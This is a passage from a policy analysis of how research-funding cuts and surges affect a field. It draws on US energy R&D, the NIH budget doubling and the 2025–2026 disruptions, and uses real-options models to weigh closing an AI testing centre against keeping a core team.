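Margolis and Kammen wrote that the cutbacks "had a significant impact on innovation in the energy sector". Their two series rise and fall together, but this correlation overstates the effect of the cuts. Expensive oil gives governments a reason to fund energy research and inventors a reason to work on energy with their own money, so both series would have fallen when oil became cheap even if public research had achieved nothing.

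The economist David Popp tried to separate these influences in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002), using American patents from 1970 to 1994. He found that energy prices and the quality of existing knowledge both strongly affected innovation. He measured that quality by how often later patents cited earlier ones. In the paper's 1999 working version, the quality of knowledge declined over time for most technologies, which suggests that inventors had used up the easier ideas.

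In the working version, Popp also estimates the effect of federal research spending on private inventors. He used the president's party and the previous year's budget to isolate changes in spending that energy prices had not caused. This method is imperfect because the previous year's budget responded to that year's prices. The effect was close to zero across all technologies combined. For technologies that supply energy, such as solar and wind, a 10% increase in federal spending was associated with roughly 2.6% more patents.

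Solar patent applications by private American inventors peaked at 367 in 1977 and fell to 208 by 1981. Energy prices were still rising and Reagan's cuts had not yet taken effect, so the cuts can't explain that part of the decline. A larger fall followed, to 26 in 1990.

Researchers disagree about the role of prices. A study of the United States, Japan and the major European countries from 1976 to 1997, *Do energy prices induce progress in energy-related technology*, found that energy prices had no significant positive effect on patents. If so, the oil price explains less of the decline, and the cuts may explain more.

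Dugoua and colleagues used a cleaner test. Each year the Energy Department requests an amount for each technology, and Congress usually provides a different one. The researchers predicted what Congress would provide from the request and from which party held power, then treated the remaining difference as chance. A senator on the relevant committee with a national laboratory in his state can produce such a difference. Because the researchers compared technologies within the same year, oil price changes that affect all technologies equally do not distort the estimate. They found that 10% more accumulated funding leads to about 2% to 4% more dissertations and a similar increase in patents. The method assumes that Congress knows no more than the department about which technologies are promising, which seems reasonable.

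This allows a rough estimate of how much the American stop reduced patenting. If accumulated funding had fallen by 81%, as the yearly budget did between 1978 and 1998, the same relationship would imply 28% to 48% fewer patents. Margolis and Kammen's patent count fell by 76%. On a logarithmic scale, which is fairer for comparing such large percentage falls, the public cuts would account for between a quarter and a half of the decline. The true share is probably towards the low end, because accumulated funding falls more slowly than a yearly budget and the patent count reached its lowest point in 1994, before the budget did. The calculation also applies a result from fairly small surprises to a very large cut, so the estimate is not very reliable.

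The cost of each lost patent is even harder to estimate. Dugoua and colleagues estimate that an additional patent takes $1 million to $2.5 million of federal money, and an additional dissertation $3 million to $6 million. In the working version of his paper, Popp estimates over $100 million per patent. He left out patents held by government agencies and counted only 22 groups of technologies, which may explain part of the gap. But because the estimates differ by at least forty times, the cost per patent is basically unknown. Patent counts also leave out most of the value of trained people.

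### What the cuts ended

Some of the projects deserved to end. Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980, after the second oil shock, to support commercial plants making oil substitutes from coal, shale and similar materials. Breetz (2012), in *Fueled by Crisis*, counts it among three American "crash programs" for alternative fuels that followed energy shocks. Under the law, the corporation was to close "in no event prior to September 1992". According to Resources' *The death of synfuels*, Reagan signed a bill in December 1985 that overrode this provision and closed the corporation by mid-April 1986.

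The case for closing the Synthetic Fuels Corporation was strong. The Heritage Foundation's *Salvaging the Synthetic Fuels Corporation* (1985) argued that better energy efficiency and oil discoveries outside the Persian Gulf had made the work less urgent, and that falling oil prices had weakened the case for such huge investments. Heritage is a conservative think tank that opposes industrial subsidies, but it was right about the price of oil. Few of the corporation's projects had survived even before it closed. Resources' *Synfuels* noted with surprise that four of those still in negotiation planned to use tar sands, of which the United States has far less than coal or oil shale.

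Congress had funded the corporation as insurance against another oil shock, so it may have been worth something even if no shock came. But building commercial plants was a very expensive form of insurance, and continued research would have kept the technology available for much less.

The cuts went beyond weak projects. Efficiency and renewable energy were cut by more than the average in 1982, although the high cost of synthetic fuel was no evidence against solar panels or better insulation. GAO's *Energy R&D* (1987), a review by Congress's audit office, found that the department had moved most of its research towards early-stage work but had made an exception for civilian nuclear reactors, which it shielded from major reductions. That protection did not last, and by 1995 American spending on nuclear research was at least 70% below its 1980 level.

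The research that survived may have been better on average. *They Don't Invent Them Like They Used To* reports that later inventors were more likely to cite government patents filed in or after 1981 than earlier ones, which came from more applied work. The fall in the budget therefore probably exaggerates the fall in useful research. The finding also fits the Cato Institute's complaint that governments spend too much on research with little public benefit, although Cato, a libertarian think tank, draws a broader conclusion than the energy record supports.

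Solar power became far cheaper despite unstable research budgets, which is the best argument that stops do little lasting harm. The OECD puts the cost of installing a large solar plant at about $106 per watt in 1976 and $0.69 in 2024, a fall of more than 99%. But the United States was not the only country funding solar. Nemet and colleagues note that Japan's research spending and Germany's support for renewable energy were considerably more stable than American policy, so development could continue when American interest faded. The fall in cost also doesn't show how much sooner solar could have become cheap without the stops. Costs fell by about 10% a year on average. If the stops delayed the whole decline by five years, which is a guess, buyers in any given year paid about 70% more than they would have otherwise.

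### What carries over to AI safety

A stop in AI safety work would probably damage staffing and know-how much as it did in energy research, since AI evaluation also depends on tacit judgement and on specialists who take years to train. A programme can roughly estimate how much knowledge it would lose by asking new staff to repeat an old evaluation using only the written record. If they need nearly as long as the original team did, most of the knowledge is in people's heads and will be lost when those people leave.

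The most important difference between energy and AI safety is that energy has a price. When oil was cheap, officials had a real but incomplete reason to think that the need for alternatives had fallen, and funding began to return when oil became expensive again. AI risk has no market price that falls when the danger falls. Cuts to AI safety research are therefore more likely to follow perceived risk alone, and there is less reason to expect the funding to return before something goes wrong. Even in energy, the price left out the damage from climate change, so cheap oil weakened support for low-carbon research while the need for it was growing, a problem to which AI safety research is always exposed.

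Governments also respond to things other than prices. *Energy innovation funding and institutions in major economies* (2022) covers eight economies from 2000 to 2018 and links growth in clean-energy research to competition with China and to Mission Innovation, an agreement among governments to double their spending on it. Stimulus money after the financial crisis raised only fossil and nuclear research. Competition between countries might also support AI evaluation, but it would probably favour tests of other countries' models, which already make up most of what the American centre publishes.

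Knowledge about AI also ages faster. Grubler and Nemet put the yearly loss of knowledge at about 10% for American wind power and 32% for computers, and tests of frontier models may lose their value faster than either. If they lose half their value each year, only an eighth is left after three years. An archive of good reports would therefore be worth much less to an AI programme than it was to solar thermal power, which it served for fifteen years. The main loss in a stop would be the tests that nobody wrote and the people who could have written them.

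Many energy specialists left for other industries when their boom ended, and their skills became outdated. A researcher who loses a job in AI safety, by contrast, can often move to a company that builds frontier models and keep the same skills current. A funder who can match the salary might then be able to rehire quickly. In the meantime, some of these researchers would be speeding up the technology whose risks they used to study, a harm with no real counterpart in the history of energy research.

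## Estimating the cost of a surge: the doubling of the NIH budget

Energy research is better evidence on the cost of a stop than on the cost of the surge before it, because oil prices were rising along with the budgets. A later surge in American medical research funding is easier to study. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a federal agency, funds most of the country's academic medical research, mainly through grants to universities. Its budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, and then growth almost stopped.

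In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, the economists Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) studied the NIH doubling as a warning to other fields. A bipartisan group in Congress had wanted to double the budget over ten years, but President Bill Clinton's administration chose five. George W. Bush's administration completed the doubling and then held the budget roughly flat. By 2007 the budget was worth 6.6% less than in 2004 after adjusting for consumer prices, and 10.9% less after adjusting for the cost of biomedical research, which rises faster.

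### What happened when growth ended

NIH's main grant, the R01, pays for a project run by one senior scientist with a team. Freeman and Van Reenen give these figures for it:

| | 1997 | 2003 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications for new grants | 14,814 | 18,738 | 22,150 | 20,651 |
| New grants awarded | 3,476 | 4,526 | 3,612 | 3,961 |
| Success rate, new grants | 23.5% | 24.2% | 16.3% | 19.2% |
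| Success rate, renewals | 47.6% | 49.4% | 35.0% | 37.5% |

Between 2003 and 2006 NIH made 20% fewer new awards while applications rose by 18%, so the success rate fell by a third.

Freeman and Van Reenen's model can explain why scientists applied more often as their chances got worse. A second proposal is useful only if the first one fails, so it adds q(1 − q)V to a scientist's expected funding, where q is the chance that any one proposal wins and V is the value of the grant. In the model, a scientist writes the second proposal if this gain outweighs the effort of writing it. If a grant is worth ten times that effort, a second proposal is worthwhile when q is between about 11% and 89%. A leading scientist whose chance falls from 95% to 75% therefore starts writing two. By 2007 successful applicants were submitting about two proposals for each grant they won, and the extra writing left scientists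 with less time for research and for reviewing each other's proposals.

Much of the harm fell on young researchers. Graduate students and postdocs (researchers with a doctorate on temporary contracts) do most of the hands-on work in biomedical labs, so labs hire them when money arrives. The number of postdocs rose quickly during the doubling, with much of the increase coming from abroad, while the number of scientists leading labs barely changed. In the 1970s, about three-quarters of postdocs found academic jobs. Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20% to 30% of the larger group in the 2000s to find academic research positions.

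The success rate also fell for established scientists. Among applicants who had held NIH grants before, it dropped from 35.1% in 2003 to 23.6% in 2006, a slightly larger proportional fall than for first-time applicants, whose rate dropped from 20.5% to 14.7%. But most of those first-time applicants were already assistant professors, and the average first-time winner in 2005 was almost 43. Postdocs rarely apply for R01s, so the award statistics miss most of the people in the weakest position. The doubling did not create their problem, because the life sciences had already gone from about one postdoc for every two tenured academics in 1987 to about three for every four by 1999.

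### The accelerator model

Freeman and Van Reenen explain the slump with the accelerator model, which economists use to show why business investment swings more widely than demand. A firm that needs a bigger factory invests heavily until it has one, and afterwards it only replaces what wears out. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a version of the study for general readers, federal research spending takes the place of demand and newly hired researchers take the place of investment. The equation has the same form as the one for knowledge in energy research, but K now counts scientists:

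K(t) = (1 − δ) × K(t − 1) + I(t)

Here δ is the fraction of scientists who leave research each year and I is the number of newly trained scientists who enter. An invented example shows how a slump follows from growth alone:

1. A field has 1,000 scientists and 5% leave each year, so there are 50 openings a year.
2. A funder decides to raise the number to 1,500 in five years. Each year the field needs 100 extra people as well as replacements, so openings jump to 150 in the first year and reach 170 in the fifth.
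3. Universities see plenty of jobs and admit doctoral students to match. Their training takes about five years.
4. In the sixth year the field has its 1,500 scientists and needs only replacements. Openings fall to 75.
5. The 170 students who started in the fifth year graduate in the tenth and compete for 75 openings.

Openings fall by 56% although nobody has cut anything. If the same growth takes ten years, openings peak at about 123 and then drop to 75, a fall of 39%. Slower growth makes the slump smaller but doesn't remove it. Anyone expanding AI safety training can do the same calculation, and should compare the number of trainees with the openings expected after growth ends rather than with today's openings.

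Grants follow the same arithmetic. Most of NIH's grant money goes to projects already under way, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026). The money for new projects therefore comes from expiring grants and any increase in the budget. Suppose every grant lasts four years and costs 1 a year, so that a steady budget of 100 pays for 25 new grants annually. If the budget rises by 20 a year for five years, the agency can make 45 new grants in each of the first four years and 65 in the fifth. When the budget then levels off at 200, new grants fall back to 45, a drop of 31%. This mechanism is enough to explain the actual fall in NIH's new awards, though inflation made it worse.

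### Why fast growth costs more

Rapid growth is also expensive while it is happening. Adjustment costs are convex if they rise more than proportionally with the size of the change. For example, Freeman and Van Reenen suggest that building five labs at once is likely to be more than five times as disruptive as building one.

Suppose the adjustment cost in any year is c × h², where h is the number of people hired that year and c is a constant. Hiring 100 people in one year costs 100² × c, or 10,000c. Hiring 20 a year for five years costs 5 × 20² × c, or 2,000c. The programme ends up with the same 100 people, but the adjustment cost is five times as high if it hires them all in one year.

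How much a funder saves by going slowly depends on how steeply cost rises with the rate of hiring. If cost rises with the power 1.5 instead of the square, the fast route costs about 2.2 times as much as the slow one, and if cost is proportional to hiring, the two cost the same. Freeman and Van Reenen accept that a sudden jump would be best if most of the cost were fixed and irreversible, but they think this is a poor description of research as a whole. They cite studies that found larger adjustment costs for research than for other kinds of investment, but they assumed the convex shape and did not measure it at NIH.

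The slow route also gets less work done, which the example leaves out. Over the five years it provides 300 person-years, compared with 500 if everyone starts at once. It is better only if the missing 200 person-years are worth less than the 8,000c saved, and whether AI safety can wait is a separate, hard question.

### What the doubling bought

There is little evidence that the extra money produced extra science. Freeman and Van Reenen point out that the number of biomedical papers from American labs grew steadily after 1999, with no visible jump. They also cite a comparison of scientists who narrowly won or narrowly missed an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000. Winning made only a small difference to how much they published, although the difference was larger for younger scientists.

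The working paper *Does more money lead to more innovation?* (Lerchenmueller, 2018) reports a less favourable result. It compares scientists who won their first R01 before the doubling with those who won it towards the end, matching each group with similar scientists who had not yet won one. For the later winners, the doubling was associated with 14% fewer papers in the five years after the award, 16% fewer citations and 9% less novelty. Lerchenmueller attributes this to top scientists choosing safer projects when money is plentiful. But those five years ran well into the slowdown, when grant-holders were writing extra proposals and worrying about renewal, so the slowdown may have caused some of the decline.

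The doubling paid for a great deal of research and training. NIH was funding 33,703 research grants in 1998 and 46,081 in 2003, and the number stayed above the 2003 level through 2007. By Freeman and Van Reenen's figures, the doubling raised spending by 66% after adjusting for research costs, and the later fall of 10.9% still left it about 48% above the 1998 level. This is a milder decline than they suggest when they write that it undid much of the increase in funding.

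The gain also lasted. The Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026) reports that NIH's purchasing power fell for more than a decade after 2003, then grew from 2016 to 2023. (These figures exclude emergency money, such as the more than $10 billion from the 2009 economic stimulus, which was a second and much shorter surge.) In 2026 purchasing power was still 10.3% below the 2003 peak, which puts it roughly 50% above its 1998 level. A surge followed by stagnation can therefore leave a field much larger than before, even though it is wasteful.

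Nobody knows whether doubling the NIH budget over ten years would have produced more, because it was not tried. A slower doubling might not have happened at all. In 2006 President Bush proposed doubling basic research funding over a decade at three physical science agencies, including NIST, which now houses the American AI testing centre. Congress authorised more spending but did not appropriate the money, and funding for the physical sciences had changed only modestly by the time Freeman and Van Reenen wrote. This is a single case, but supporters of the NIH doubling could reasonably have preferred an achievable fast increase to a gradual one that Congress might have stopped in any of the five extra budgets it needed.

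### What a funding gap does to a lab

National budgets give only a rough measure of the harm from interruptions because so much else changes in the same years. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) instead compares individual labs whose R01 grants NIH eventually renewed, some of which received their money on time while others waited more than 30 days. The study used university payment records to identify the people working in each lab, and tax and earnings records to track what happened to them afterwards.

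The researchers used a difference-in-differences design. They measured how outcomes changed for staff in the interrupted labs, then subtracted the change over the same period for staff in labs with continuous funding. This removes any fixed difference between the two groups, such as higher pay in one. The estimate is correct if outcomes in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the interruption in funding.

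In labs with a single R01, a funding interruption made staff 3 percentage points (40%) more likely not to be working in the United States. About half of the people pushed out of work appear to have left the country permanently, and they became 90% less likely to publish in a given year. Those who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than their continuously funded peers, and the effects of interruptions were largest for trainees.

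These are large effects for a delay, given that every lab in the comparison eventually got its renewal. Tham and colleagues also found that short gaps did no less harm than long ones. One plausible reason is that people start looking for other work when funding is uncertain, and have accepted another job by the time the money arrives. A promise that funding will probably resume may therefore do little to keep a team together.

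The researchers found no effect in labs with several R01s, presumably because another grant could pay the staff for a while. This supports counting a programme's funding sources when checking how exposed it is to losing one.

The study does not measure the damage at the end of the doubling. When a whole field slows down, people who lose their jobs have fewer labs to move to, so the harm to each of them could be greater than after an isolated gap.

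### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

For fiscal year 2026, Donald Trump's administration proposed cutting the NIH budget by 40.6%, to $27.9 billion, which is close to the 2003 budget before adjusting for inflation. Congress instead provided $47.5 billion, a rise of 1.0%. *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (Kim, 2026) cites experts who said the disruption was deeper than the small change in the total suggests.

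The administration terminated or froze more than 3,800 grants from NIH and the National Science Foundation in 2025, with about $3 billion unspent, according to Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025*. Delays affected many more labs. AAMC found that NIH's grant spending from May to July 2025 was running about 20% behind the previous year. NIH caught up by the end of September, but then the government shut down for six weeks. By the end of March 2026, NIH had made 54% fewer new grants and competitive renewals than by the same point two years earlier, though it finished the year only 2% below the 2024 total.

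An annual count would miss most of this. A lab whose renewal arrived in August instead of March still counts as funded in 2026, but it had the kind of funding gap that Tham and colleagues studied. Their estimates come from ordinary years, so they don't apply exactly, but they suggest that NIH lost trained people in 2026 even while spending its whole grants budget.

In 2025 NIH also began paying many more grants in full at the start, instead of one year at a time as it normally does. The share of competitive research project grants paid upfront rose from about 10% to 25%. A four-year grant paid this way takes all four years' money from one year's budget, leaving less for other grants. This helps explain why the number of grants of all kinds fell from about 64,000 in 2024 to 56,600 in 2026 although NIH spent its full budget. According to ITIF (2025), NIH made 24% fewer R01 awards in 2025 and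 supported fewer early-career researchers than in any similar period since 2016.

In a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Andrew Nixon, a spokesman for the health department, blamed the shutdown for the delays and argued that upfront payment would help sustain long-term research, especially for younger scientists. The shutdown explains the slow start to fiscal 2026 but not the slowdown that began in February 2025. His argument for upfront payment is stronger, because a scientist who already has four years' money is safer from the next budget round, and once the change is complete, later budgets have fewer old commitments to pay. However, scientists who apply during the transition lose out.

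*Before the Exodus?* reports a survey of 916 biomedical doctoral students and postdocs soon after the policy changes began in 2025. The share who thought they were likely to stay in academia was 22 percentage points lower than the share who recalled thinking so six months earlier, and the share who thought they were likely to stay in the United States was 21 points lower. The survey measured intentions, and respondents may have misremembered their earlier views. But the number of graduate students did fall in 2025, according to AIBS's *Latest Public Policy Report* (2026), a bulletin for biologists. The bulletin also reports that the Senate has proposed $500 million more for NIH. If that money comes, it may arrive just as fewer new researchers are finishing their training, the reverse of the accelerator problem.

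The dispute was still open in early December 2026. The White House budget office had proposed a rule that would make it easier to cancel grants even when the research was on track. Congress temporarily blocked the rule. According to *Finalize FY27 Appropriations and Block the OMB Proposed Rule*, an appeal by Research!America, which lobbies for research funding, both the block and the government's current funding expire on 11 December.

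### Saving part of a surge for the slowdown

Freeman and Van Reenen's main remedy is to set money aside while it is plentiful. Each research grant would include an extra "stabilization" overhead, on top of the usual overhead for an institution's shared costs, such as buildings and administration. Universities would have to pay this extra money into a fund and, when government spending levels off, use it for bridge support, which keeps a lab going between grants. Alternatively, the government could divert some of its tax credits for company research into a fund for basic research. Freeman and Van Reenen concede that it is hard to predict how well either idea would work.

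If universities paid 3% of each grant into such a fund for five years, it would hold roughly 15% of one year's funding, enough to run every lab for about 55 days. If only one lab in five had a funding gap, the money could support each of those labs for about nine months. In a general slowdown, with three labs in five needing help, it would last about three months. The fund would work well against scattered delays but less well against the end of a surge, the problem it was designed to address.

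Spending more on overhead is also unpopular. In February 2025 NIH tried to cap it at 15% of a grant's direct costs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration*, overhead accounted for $9.3 billion of the $33 billion that NIH awarded in 2024. Courts blocked the cap, and an appeal failed in January 2026. Congress had barred NIH from changing its overhead policies, and that bar would probably also stop NIH from adding a stabilisation charge without new legislation.

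A university would need to own the reserve outright, because the government has shown it will try to take back unspent grant money. A foundation funding AI safety research could state in the grant agreement that the research group keeps the reserve even if the foundation later withdraws.

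## Deciding whether to stop, keep a core team or carry on

A reserve can keep a research group together between grants, but the funder still has to decide whether the work is worth continuing. The decision is hard because nobody knows during a lull whether the need will return, and a closed programme may take years to rebuild. Economists have studied similar decisions about mines, factories and power plants using real-options theory, which puts a value on being able to decide later, when more is known.

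### The value of waiting

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) shows that the investment rule taught to business students fails when the investor can't get the money back and could have waited. The rule is to invest in a project if its expected income, discounted to today's money, is at least as large as its cost.

In his example, a factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At 10% interest, building now brings an expected profit of $300. A firm that waits a year can see the new price and build only if it has gone up. It gives up the first year's sale and has only a 50% chance of building, yet its expected profit in today's money is $386. Being able to wait is therefore worth $86.

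The result depends on the factory's cost and on whether the firm can resell it. If the factory costs less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the sale it would lose by waiting matters more than the risk of a bad price. If the firm could resell the factory for what it paid, it would have no reason to wait, whatever the factory cost. Few investments are that easy to undo. Pindyck counts hiring as partly irreversible, because recruiting, training and dismissing people is expensive, so the theory also applies to a programme that consists mostly of staff. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) develops the theory into a general account of when firms should invest, including when they should hire.

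Many projects take years to build, and the builder can often pause partway. *Stepwise Green Investment under Policy Uncertainty* (Chronopoulos, Hagspiel and Fleten, 2016) reports that Majd and Pindyck (1987) showed that ordinary valuations undervalue such projects because they leave out the value of being able to adjust along the way.

Slow construction also makes waiting riskier, because a firm that starts building only after the price has risen misses several good years. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, finds that uncertainty reduces investment when construction is quick. When construction is slow enough, some uncertainty increases investment, and only a larger amount reduces it. The same may well be true of safety work with a five-year lead time, although the model is about profit-seeking firms and doesn't show how long the lead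 time would have to be for a public programme.

### Why it can be right to carry on at a loss

Closing a programme can be as hard to undo as building one. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, modelled a firm whose selling price moves at random and which must pay each time it enters the market. He found that the firm should enter only when the price is well above its costs and leave only when the price is well below them. Between those two prices, the firm should stay as it is, whether active or idle. Economists call this dependence on the past hysteresis.

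The gap between the two prices can be wide. Suppose a business costs 30 to enter, 10 a year to run and nothing to leave, interest is 5%, and yearly income fluctuates by about 20% with no trend. If the owner ignored uncertainty, the firm would enter when income passed 11.5, which covers running costs and interest on the entry cost, and leave when it fell below 10. Solving Dixit's equations with these invented figures gives about 17.4 for entry and 6.9 for exit. An active firm should therefore tolerate losses of up to 3.1 a year, because leaving could mean paying 30 to come back. Dixit (1992) observes in *Investment and Hysteresis* that real firms often absorb operating losses for long periods before they close.

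The choice depends heavily on what happens to an investment while it is idle. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* points out that in Dixit's 1989 model an investment rusts as soon as the firm stops using it, whereas Dixit and Pindyck's book also covers investments that a firm can mothball, or preserve for later use. Keeping a core team is a way to mothball a research programme. Without one, the programme is closer to rusting, since much of its know-how leaves with the staff.

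Research is sometimes an exception to the advice to carry on. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, models a firm that pays for research until it makes a discovery, which comes at a random time, and then sells the patent at its current value. If the firm makes the discovery while the patent is worth little, it can't make it again when the patent would be worth more. When restarting costs little and discoveries come quickly, the firm should therefore suspend research while it still expects a profit. In one example, her formula implies stopping once the patent is worth less than about 1.4 times the expected cost of the discovery. This assumes that starting and stopping cost nothing, interest is 5%, the patent's value fluctuates by 20% a year without a trend, and a discovery takes five years on average.

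Most AI safety research is different, because a method for controlling AI is still available later if someone discovers it early. Tests of particular models are closer to Weeds's case. Detailed tests written during a lull may be out of date before anyone needs them, so a team may do better to maintain its equipment and skills and write the tests later.

### A testing centre in a lull

An invented example shows how to compare closing a programme with keeping some or all of it. A government runs a centre that tests AI models, but the tests aren't needed for now, perhaps because companies have stopped developing the kind of system the centre was built to examine. If the need returns while no centre is working, the public suffers harm worth 20 a year.

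| | Cost in each year of the lull | Cost when the need returns |
|---|---|---|
| Close the centre | 0 | 90 (restart 30, plus three years of harm at 20) |
| Keep a core team | 2 | 25 (restart 5, plus one year of harm at 20) |
| Keep the centre in full operation | 10 | 0 |

If q is the chance in any year that the need returns, the expected cost per year is 90q for closure, 2 + 25q for the core team and 10 for full operation. Closure is cheapest when q is below about 3% (90q = 2 + 25q at q = 2/65), and full operation is cheapest when q is above 32% (2 + 25q = 10 at q = 8/25). The core team is cheapest between those values.

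If q is 10%, keeping a core team costs 4.5 a year on average, compared with 9 for closing and 10 for carrying on in full. Decision-makers who considered only closing the centre or keeping all of it would miss the best option.

The example rests on several assumptions:

- The chance q is known and stays the same every year.
- The centre does nothing useful during the lull, so full operation is pure insurance.
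- Closing costs nothing in itself. Severance pay would make it less attractive.
- The core team really can restore the centre in one year, with money available when it asks.
- Somebody notices at once that the need has returned. A closed centre can't do this, which is another advantage of a core team.

The calculation also doesn't discount future costs, but discounting them at 5% a year moves the two boundaries only slightly, to about 3.2% and 34%.

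The harm from being unprepared matters much more, and is also the hardest figure to estimate. This table changes it and leaves everything else alone:

| Harm per year without a working centre | Close | Keep a core team | Full operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | q below 8% | q above 8% | Never |
| 20 | q below 3% | q from 3% to 32% | q above 32% |
| 100 | q below 0.9% | q from 0.9% to 7.6% | q above 7.6% |

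The top row applies to a budget official who counts only the government's own spending. On those figures full operation is never worth paying for, and the official will want to close the centre even if there is a 7% chance each year that it will be needed. The official can reach this conclusion without making an arithmetical mistake or believing that AI is safe, because the harm falls on somebody else's budget.

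### Learning more before closing

Officials will rarely agree on q, but they may be able to learn more about it. Suppose it is either 1%, so that the centre should close, or 10%, so that it should keep a core team. Discounted at 5% a year over the whole lull, the expected costs are:

| | If q is 1% | If q is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Close now | 15 | 60 |
| Keep a core team throughout | 39 | 31 |

If the government had to make one permanent choice, it should keep the core team only if it thought the higher chance at least 45% likely. But if a study will settle the question in a year, and the government can still close the centre then, it should keep the team for that year as long as the higher chance is more than about 4.5% likely. Keeping the team for one unnecessary year wastes only 1.4, whereas closing it wrongly costs an extra 29. Closing it now and rebuilding after the study wouldn't help,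 because the restart cost of 30 would use up the whole saving. If the study takes five years, the threshold rises to about 17%. The possibility of learning more is therefore a much stronger reason to keep the team when there is a date by which the question will be settled.

The same reasoning can favour delaying spending. If the study might show that nobody needs a specialised secure laboratory with no other use, the government should usually wait for the result before building one. Uncertainty is a reason both to postpone expensive steps that are hard to undo and to keep capacity that is slow to rebuild. During a lull, a testing programme might therefore rent computers rather than buy them and add new staff in stages, while keeping its experienced staff.

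### What option models say about energy research

Researchers have applied the theory to public energy programmes. After fuel prices fell in the 1980s, some critics argued that federal research on renewable energy was no longer worth its cost. In *Real Options Valuation of US Federal Renewable Energy Research, Development, Demonstration, and Deployment*, Siddiqui, Marnay and Wiser (2005) examined a programme loosely based on the federal one. The programme they examined costs $250 million a year for up to twenty years and gradually lowers the cost of renewable electricity from 6 to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

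The first valuation of the research used a single forecast, in which electricity from fossil fuels starts at 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour and becomes steadily more expensive. On that forecast, the research was worth minus $2.5 billion, because it would cost about $4 billion in today's money and renewable power would be cheaper than fossil power for too few years to repay that.

They then let the fossil cost go up or down at random each year, with the same average path, which produced a tree of possible futures. They worked backwards from the last year to find whether it was best at each branch to deploy the technology, continue the research or abandon it for good. The research was now worth between $6 billion and $15 billion, depending on how much fuel costs fluctuated. The sign changed because this method, unlike a single forecast, accounts for the option not to deploy renewable power. If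 fossil fuels become very expensive, cheaper renewable power saves a great deal, and if they become cheap, the country loses only what it spent on research.

The option to abandon the research was worth almost nothing, at most $0.34 billion, because the programme was so cheap compared with its possible benefits that ending it early could save little. But the model understates the value of a pause, because it doesn't allow a manager to resume abandoned research.

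The dollar figures are unreliable in other ways. The model assumes that the research succeeds and that fossil electricity reaches an average of 7.3 cents by 2025, well above the government's forecast at the time. The research was also worth less when fuel costs were more volatile, the opposite of what you would expect of insurance. Siddiqui and colleagues explain that volatile costs lead to early deployment, and research in their model has to stop once deployment begins. They call the work a crude first step, but it is still good evidence that a valuation based on one forecast can get even the sign of the value wrong.

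Research that opens up an option can also be worth delaying if it is expensive to start. *How to Proceed with Competing Alternative Energy Technologies* (Siddiqui and Fleten, 2010) models a firm that pays $1 billion to start improving a new energy technology and can deploy it later. Under the paper's formula and example figures, if nothing were uncertain, the firm should deploy as soon as the price of electricity matched the technology's running cost. If the price fluctuates by 20% a year and the running cost by 10%, the firm should wait until the price is about 1.27 times the cost. Greater uncertainty delays deployment but makes the option to deploy more valuable. It also delays the $1 billion programme, since that money can't be recovered. So the energy models support continuing a cheap programme more clearly than starting an expensive one.

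AI safety has no equivalent of a fuel price from which to estimate how much the risk fluctuates. Even in energy, price fluctuations may not capture the main risk. Siddiqui and colleagues suspected that people want renewable technology in reserve mostly because they fear a sudden change, such as strict limits on carbon emissions, which their model did not include. For AI, the important changes may also come suddenly, when a new model can do something dangerous that earlier ones could not. An official could still draw the tree by hand, with a few possible futures and a rough probability for each. The probabilities would be guesses, but other people could see and dispute them.

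### When investors expect the policy to change

An unreliable government adds to the uncertainty others face. Pindyck suggests that stable and credible policy may encourage investment more than tax incentives or lower interest rates do. Blyth and colleagues (2007), as summarised by Chronopoulos and colleagues, found that uncertain carbon prices create a risk premium in power generation, so investors want a higher expected return before they build. A government that can't commit to a climate policy may therefore have to offer more to get the same result. Flexibility can offset some of this. Blyth and colleagues also found that a company may build a coal plant sooner if it can add carbon capture equipment later.

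In a model by Chronopoulos and colleagues, a company can choose when to build a renewable power plant and how large to make it. It receives a subsidy on top of the electricity price, but each year there is a fixed chance that the government will withdraw the subsidy for good. This risk makes the company invest sooner, to collect the subsidy while it lasts, but build a smaller plant, because it expects less income over the plant's life. If there is no subsidy yet but one may be introduced, the company waits longer and builds a larger plant. The plant is smaller when the company expects the government to change its mind more often.

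Whether investors delay depends on the kind of change they fear. Boomsma and Linnerud (2014), reviewed by Chronopoulos and colleagues, found that investors who expect a support scheme to end delay investing if existing plants will also lose their support, but may invest sooner if existing plants will keep it. In Britain, uncertainty about a new support scheme delayed more than half of a group of wind farms that were due to be running by March 2016.

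Investors don't all respond as the theory predicts. Linnerud and colleagues (2014), also in that review, found that holders of several licences delayed investment when policy was uncertain, while those with a single licence acted as if they were following only the simple business-school rule. A small organisation may therefore take less notice of policy risk than a large one.

If AI safety groups behave like the power company in the model, a funder whose support looks temporary will get quick, small projects. The funder may take the burst of activity as a sign that its grants are effective, when the groups are avoiding projects that would take five years. Nobody has tested this for AI safety grants. A funder could check for this by comparing the planned length of projects before and after a change in how secure its budget seems.

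### Telling lower risk from lost attention

The calculations for the testing centre are only useful if q reflects the danger. When news coverage fades, officials may lower their estimate of q without having learned anything new. The best protection is to write down, when the programme is approved, which danger it addresses, how likely and harmful officials think that danger is, and which findings would change their minds. Anyone who later proposes to stop because the risk has fallen should have to name a finding made since the last renewal and explain how much it changes the estimate.

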